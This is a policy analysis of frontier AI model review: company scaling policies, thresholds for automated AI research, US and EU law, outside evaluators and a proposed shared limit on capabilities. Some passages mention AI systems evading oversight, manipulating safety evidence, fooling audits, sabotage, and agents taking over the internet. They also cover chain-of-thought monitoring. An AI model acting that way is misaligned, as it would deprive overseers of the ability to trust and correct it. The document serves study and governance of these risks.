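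Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Amodei took a milder position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow down and describes steps that Anthropic has taken alone.

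Even if Anthropic shouldn't stop developing AI, a two-month review may be worthwhile. RogerDearnaley, arguing against stopping, supposes that AI development has roughly an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped and a rival took over, the chance would fall by 20 percentage points. A limited review is much less risky. If it raised the chance of success under Anthropic from 80% to 85%, it would be worthwhile as long as it had less than a 20% chance of making the company lose its lead.

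The argument also depends heavily on the gap between 80% and 60%, which nobody has measured. Every leading company may believe it is the safest, in which case none will slow down.

Many critics reject the idea that Anthropic should be the company in front. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the company's stock market debut, accuses it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signatories also object that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

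The signatories do not share an alternative plan. They include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies with "e/acc", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Their agreement is evidence of broad distrust of Anthropic, but not that a pause by one company would work.

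Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers the competition argument more directly. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because job candidates and customers value them. Mowshowitz replies that by competing for the lead, Anthropic also pushes rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others to some extent from second place. If so, a lead is worth less than the competition argument implies, and a company gives up less when a review shortens that lead.

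In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that any company can weigh these tradeoffs fairly when its own money is at stake. He points out that Amodei was very concerned about AI's risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. The six-week delay, announced after Karpf wrote, shows that Anthropic will give up some time, though perhaps not as much as an impartial reviewer might ask.

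### The Institute for Progress on preparing to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research, or roughly, to limit its speed. In August, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, examined their case in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It found good evidence that AI companies are moving quickly towards full automation, but much less evidence on how much this would accelerate capabilities or what harm would follow.

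They warn against deciding to slow down without careful thought, because more advanced AI could bring economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. At the time, Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic and the high scores of the autumn models have since strengthened the case that progress is speeding up, but neither shows much about how large the risks are.

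Fist and colleagues propose deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers with existing models, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks. Fist and colleagues say progress under this scheme could still be much faster than it is today.

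Moving researchers from the next model to existing ones would reduce both downsides of a delay. People would get more benefit from existing models while they waited for better ones, and less progress would build up before the next model because fewer people would be working on it. But companies have strong reasons to keep their best researchers on the next model, and the paper leaves open how far the government should influence where resources go.

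They think doing nothing could also lead to a harmful slowdown. If automation caused visible harm and the government had no plan, public pressure could produce crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. That would slow research and deprive everyone of computing power for useful work.

They recommend 23 preparatory steps that should be worthwhile even if the danger never materialises, but they don't argue that current automation already justifies slowing down. Each step should focus on serious, irreversible harm, avoid putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, and hold back the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

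- Companies would publish more about how they automate research, and Congress would require them to disclose how they manage its risks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, would get at least $84 million a year. It would also draft guidelines on risk thresholds, human oversight and how to reallocate resources.
- Government and industry would develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips, for example by measuring electricity use or rerunning a sample of the work. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology.
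- The government would invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and tighten controls on chip exports.

Most of these steps take little research time, so the objection that review causes delay hardly applies to them. They also reduce the delay from a later review, since reviewers who already have staff, data and agreed thresholds can start at once. However, the steps help only if they are completed in time. Verification technology is immature, and the current pace of research leaves little time to develop it.

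### Who gets to decide what is safe?

Whoever can hold back a model has power over everyone who wants to use it. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, as saying it is risky to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a commercial interest in this view, but the worry applies whichever company makes the decision.

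A review that delays only public release can widen the gap between the models a company uses itself and those it offers the public. Fist and colleagues worry that automated research could also widen this gap, giving the company economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. At three times the old pace of research, a two-month review before release adds 7 points to the gap. A delay before internal use avoids this, although Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research on capabilities.

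Expensive reviews also favour big companies. A small developer could not match the six-month safety analysis of Claude Opus 4. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulation to slow its rivals, which the company denies. Governments could limit this effect by requiring the most demanding reviews only for the most capable models, but a small company that built one would still face the full cost.

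Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. But letting companies decide whether to build or release a model also concentrates power. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Independent reviewers who have a limited mandate and publish their reasons would be less of a threat than a regulator with broad discretion, but they may change nothing if they have no authority.

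### When is review worth the delay?

A review is worth its delay if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost:

p × q × u × L > C

Here p is the chance that the review finds a serious problem, q is the chance that the finding changes the decision, L is the harm the problem would do, u is the share of that harm that nobody could undo after release, and C is the value lost to the delay.

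A two-month review delays two months of progress at the old pace. At triple the pace, it delays what would once have taken six months. Suppose the review has a 2% chance of finding a serious problem, the finding has a 50% chance of changing the decision, and nobody could undo the harm after release. At the old pace, the review is worthwhile if the harm would be worse than losing 200 months of progress. At triple the pace, the threshold is 600 months of progress at the old pace. If people could undo 90% of the harm, that threshold would rise to 6,000 months.

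Reviewers are more likely to find a problem if they have good tests and can learn from the model they are studying. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have revealed little about later dangers. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. Even a long review is much less useful if it repeats tests that are no longer adequate for the model.

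A finding can change the decision only if it arrives in time and somebody is willing to act on it. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report came too late to affect the release of Sonnet 4.5. The later six-week delay gives safety work a better chance of affecting the decision, because Anthropic hasn't begun the training run and says it is prepared to postpone it again.

Some harms are much easier to undo than others. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall stolen weights or a virus built with a model's help. Fist and colleagues note that early access can help defenders patch software flaws, but that biological threats seem much harder to patch. That is a reason to spend more review time on biological dangers and to let defenders use the time before release to patch software.

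By the same formula, a review may also be worth more to the public than to the developer. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a review had a 1% chance of finding a problem that would do $300 billion of damage, and the developer had a 50% chance of acting on the finding, the review would be worth $1.5 billion. Most of that damage would fall on other people, while the developer would bear much of the cost of delay, so a developer that considers only its own losses will review too little.

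Faster research does not always call for shorter reviews, because it can raise the harm at stake as well as the cost of review. The table shows a case in which research has become three times as fast and reviewers are just as likely to find and fix problems as before.

| Effect on jumps | Expected harm per decision | Cost of each week of review | Value of review relative to its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
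| Three times as big, risk proportional to size | 3× | 3× | unchanged |
| Three times as big, risk growing with the square of size | 9× | 3× | 3× |
| Same size, three times as often | 1× | 3× | one-third |

If capability jumps between models grow, and risk grows faster than the size of the jumps, longer reviews are worth the extra effort. If developers instead train models more often, long separate reviews become harder to justify, and the same effort is better used on evaluators who follow the work continuously.

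## What review is required before a new model today?

Neither US nor EU law requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. Most legal duties begin when the developer releases the model, and earlier decisions depend mainly on policies that each company wrote and can change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

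SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, which largely copies it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models describes how developers can meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

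| Decision | Main company rules | Main legal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Anthropic: a senior officer approves relevant decisions, with no set test | EU: notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations |
| Continue training | OpenAI: halt development if a model reaches the "Critical" level | EU code: run short tests at points the developer chooses |
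| Use internally | Anthropic: publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Google DeepMind: write a safety case before large-scale use of a model that reaches its research thresholds | California: send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Release | Anthropic: publish an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | California: publish a report by the release date. EU code: finish a full assessment and report to the regulator first |

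### Which models the laws cover

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

These limits are based on computing power rather than effective compute, so they don't account for algorithmic progress. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a report when releasing one of those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards for its main models anyway.

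Faster research makes the problem worse. In the worked example, algorithms improve 27× a year after the speed-up. A year after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could then match it with about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's limit. Developers usually use such gains to build stronger models, so the newest models may stay above the limits, but later models as dangerous as today's could fall below them.

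From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions. The European Commission can already designate a model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if the developer used less computing power than the EU's threshold.

### Starting a training run

The EU comes closest to regulating the start of training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which it often knows while planning the run. The code also asks developers to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached. Neither step gives the Commission a chance to approve the run. SB 53 requires a developer to have a framework, but it doesn't require a review before training starts.

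Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the responsible scaling officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. The policy sets no test that a planned model must pass, but it commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. Both depend on competitors and on "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

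The policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic would find it hard to claim a clear lead, because OpenAI's latest model is roughly level with its own on Epoch AI's index. The second situation requires evidence about every relevant competitor's precautions, which Anthropic may not be able to get. The policy allows Anthropic to pause for other reasons, as it did in November, but doesn't require it to.

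One US bill would apply to the decision to start building a model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress.

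### Continuing a run

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, even partway through a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. The tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model passed, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still leave a 1.5× margin (6/4).

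OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. The table applies these triggers to the worked example, in which effective compute grows 12× a year before the speed-up and 108× a year after it.

| Test after effective compute grows by | Time between tests before the speed-up | Time between tests after it |
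|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 4× (Anthropic, 2023) | 6.7 months | 3.6 months |
| 6× (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 8.7 months | 4.6 months |

A trigger like this limits how far a model can advance without a test, however long that takes. A calendar rule allows larger advances between tests when progress speeds up. With a test every six months, a model could gain 3.5× between tests before the speed-up and 10.4× after it, well beyond the sixfold margin. A developer worried about larger jumps should therefore prefer a trigger based on progress.

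But effective compute is an estimate, and it can miss gains from reinforcement learning or better tools. Anthropic's three-month limit was meant to cover those gains, but it proved hard to keep. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported finishing one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason before answering. In one area, the company had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it didn't think its methods could confidently predict one.

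Anthropic concluded that the deadline made teams test often at the expense of testing well. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold trigger but extended the deadline to six months of accumulated improvements. A company that must run a thorough set of tests every 3.6 months has little time to design better ones, and faster research makes this problem worse.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced the fourfold trigger. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must also analyse a model if it releases one that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas, it must analyse that model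 within 30 days.

The regular reports are again scheduled by date. At the present rate of 29 points a year, Anthropic's internal capability index rises by 7 to 15 points between reports, about twice as much as before October 2025. Unscheduled analyses depend on whether a model is "significantly" more capable, a term with no numerical threshold. This lets Anthropic respond to a jump in capability that effective compute would miss, but it also leaves the company to judge whether its own model has advanced enough to need extra work.

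#### OpenAI's rule for halting development

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, with a stricter rule for the higher one. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a higher standard of security.

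The upper threshold, "Critical", is full automation of AI research. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The framework's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking about four weeks. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

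A fivefold speedup is a high bar. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 and was released 120 days later, a rate of about 13.4 points a year. Five times that rate would be about 67 points a year. OpenAI gained roughly 13 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, at a rate of about 36 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate. Two large releases also don't show that the company has sustained the faster rate, or that AI caused it.

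A developer could therefore nearly triple the jump in capability from one model to the next, without shortening the interval between them, and remain well below the threshold for a halt under OpenAI's results-based test. OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

#### The EU code during development

Developers that sign the EU code agree to run lighter tests before the full assessment, at points they choose based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. They also agree to continue training, developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. Because developers define acceptable risk, the code's strictness depends on their criteria and the Commission's willingness to challenge them.

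### Using a model inside the company

SB 53 regulates internal use more directly than training. A large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risks and precautions before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The RAISE Act takes the same approach.

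The state can therefore learn about an internal model before the public does, but the company doesn't need the state's approval to use it. If a company starts using a model just after sending one summary, three months may pass before it sends the next. At Anthropic's current pace, its models gain about seven index points in that time.

EU duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. They may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, even though this kind of model could do the most to speed up development of the next one.

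Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the company's own process for reviewing models before internal use. Under its scaling policy, the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis starts when the company decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, not when staff begin using it. In its next regular report, the company must also reassess whether its decisions to use such models still seem reasonable. This reassessment can improve later decisions, but it can't prevent harm from those already made.

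#### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The same policy sets a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic meets it if its models can do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons that are likely to involve automated research.

The second route has several conditions.

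- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
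- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring "even greater acceleration".

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute starts out growing 9× a year, so double the rate would be 9 × 9, or 81× a year. In the worked example, the starting rate is 12× a year, so the threshold would be 144×, and the 108× a year after the speed-up would fall just short.

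The threshold depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose that something other than AI, such as hiring, had already made progress 1.3 times as fast for three model generations. Anthropic's progress would then have to reach 2.6 times the old pace to meet the threshold. If automation doubled the pace once and progress then stayed at the new rate, the threshold might not apply because of its last condition, since no further acceleration was likely. Each jump would still be twice as large for the same interval.

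Anthropic has redefined the threshold repeatedly. Until February 2026, one level covered AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but warned that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced the level with a test based on compressing two years of progress into one.

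An April update clarified that the test concerned capabilities, not researchers' productivity. A July update excluded cases in which progress was steady or slowing overall, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

These explanations are reasonable. For example, jumps would not be getting larger in the case the July update excluded. But a company that revises a threshold while its models approach it gives people reason to doubt that the threshold will ever constrain it. thezvi expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

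#### Has Anthropic met it?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on non-public evidence. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

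In the August report, Anthropic said it had not met the acceleration threshold but, as SiliconANGLE reported, was "less confident in this assessment" than before. It estimated that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but thought its models had become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

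These estimates are all far too uncertain for a gap of 0.03 to settle anything. METR concluded that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. They disagreed less about the facts than about how the public report described them.

Anthropic then changed its position in a series of documents for investors, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic warned in the first version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review and its wider assessment three days later.

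In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

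The system card and the filing are compatible, because the card assesses one model and the filing relies on expected progress. The words "observe or expect" allow a filing based on expectation, which makes sense because an acceleration shows up in test scores only after AI has done the research that caused it. If Anthropic had waited until it was certain it had observed a doubling, the next model might already have been in training.

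But outsiders can't check an unpublished forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had also seen evidence it could not describe, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic disclosed its major safety determination in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

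#### What follows from meeting it

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to take the following steps as a company.

- It will carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It had already launched some of these by April 2026.
- It will reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats or worrying behaviour by staff or models. The search will also cover training methods or data that depart from the company's published principles for Claude.
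- It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and by testing whether its auditing methods can be fooled.
- Its own testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programmes for reporting them.
- It will report on this work, and at least one expert outside party with no stake in the result will review the reports.

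These steps could make internal use much safer. Anthropic warns in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work, and complete logs would help prevent this. But the steps don't include a pause, outside approval before the next training run, or a limit on the size of the jump from one model to the next.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state-backed team nor its most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could use its models or stolen weights to greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. The developer should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence in its safety assessment. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

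It is also unclear when the rule on full outside review applies. The rule covers reports that discuss a highly capable model and omit information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it expects, but says its newest released model has not crossed it, so the duty might not apply until a later model does. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

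#### Google DeepMind's thresholds

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost.

Either level calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and stronger protection of the model's weights. Once a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case before releasing it publicly. For its research thresholds, it extended this practice to large-scale internal use. In principle this is better timed than Anthropic's rule, because the safety case has to come before the model does a large share of the research. But Google DeepMind itself decides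 whether a model has reached the level, and the acceleration test is based on what has already happened.

The forecasting firm FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch gave a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report reaching one of them by late 2027. Google DeepMind's conclusion isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies use different definitions and may be progressing at different rates.

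### Releasing a model

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far it involved outside evaluators. The law doesn't require the developer to involve outside evaluators or get state approval for the release, although a developer that makes false statements about catastrophic risk can be fined.

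The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, which would have been the only rule in either state to forbid a release because of the model's risks.

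The EU code requires more. Before release, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and send the regulator a report on the model. It must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is as safe as one it has already assessed. The second exception generally doesn't cover a model that is more capable in relevant ways than the earlier one, so the code is well suited to larger jumps in capability.

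Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers give European review more force than California's, though the Commission would normally act after release.

#### Federal reviews and the White House Accord

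Federal review in the United States is voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the testing of the models' capabilities and security.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing new models by 1 August. They met the deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details before the government briefed them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was keeping the document private. Companies that weren't briefed could struggle to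 decide whether to take part in a process they hadn't read about. The secrecy also prevents the public from judging what it means for a model to have been reviewed.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That pledge does not by itself require a company to wait for an outside review before it starts a training run, uses a model internally or releases it.

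Congress could replace much of this with a federal law. A leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was a variant of an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the bill stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that passing it would clearly be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

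### How independent are outside reviewers?

Outside reviewers depend on the company for access, and the terms have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They based their review solely on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, readers have to take the reviewers' word that the veto power did not affect what they wrote.

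On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

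The heavy redactions in METR's assessment of research acceleration showed that this remaining power matters. Under these terms, a reviewer can be honest and well informed but unable to prove it.

Anthropic's scaling policy sets better terms for reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers receive the full text apart from anything the company must remove for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the redactions in the public version but can't reveal confidential information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff.

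Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must approve the choice of reviewer and can request further reviews. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share structure that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. A report needs approval from the trust and the board only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

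Other developers keep similar controls. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish.

More evaluators would make it harder for a company to rely on one that suits it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful because a second evaluator could check the first one's results without trusting its judgement.

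#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October, saying an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

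The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control secrets, and staff who work with evaluators could break reasonable rules. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be unsure how much they can safely tell an outside reviewer. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the rules for such conversations.

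California law only partly protects employees who report dangers. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

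## Would a shared limit on capabilities work better than reviewing each model?

Developers could agree in advance on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. A shared limit caps the size of a jump in capability, whereas a reviewer can only respond after the developer has made it. The limit could not replace review, because a model below it can still be dangerous and somebody has to judge when monitoring is good enough to raise it.

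Suppose the limit is a pretraining loss of 0.70 and a company's best model has reached 0.76. The next model can lower the loss by at most 0.06, however fast research goes. Without a limit, OpenAI's pace since February 2026 would lower it by about 0.08 in six months, and three times that pace would lower it by 0.23. Developers would stay at the limit for as long as the safety work takes, then move to the next limit and stop there again.

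Anthropic's original scaling policy also divided progress into steps and required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold. But a company that passed those tests could carry on at once, whatever its rivals were doing. Under a shared limit, every company stops at the same level, and no company can resume just because one model tests well.

If a shared limit stops a company from training its next big model until monitoring improves, the company has a commercial reason to work on monitoring. It also has a reason to declare success too early, so the agreement needs an independent judge of whether monitoring has improved enough.

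### Why Pachocki chose pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits of this kind on 22 November 2026, in the post that made the company's pretraining losses public. He treats a language model as a compressor, since the better a model predicts text, the less space it needs to store that text. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. Loss could therefore serve as a shared measure of general intelligence, no matter how much of the research AI had done.

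According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take between four and a half and six months at the pace since February, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

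He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to test them and look for holes in each one's safety case. His plan therefore includes reviewing each model, starting with internal use rather than release.

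Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls this monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI rewards the results of the reasoning but avoids training the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. The company also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from customers, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

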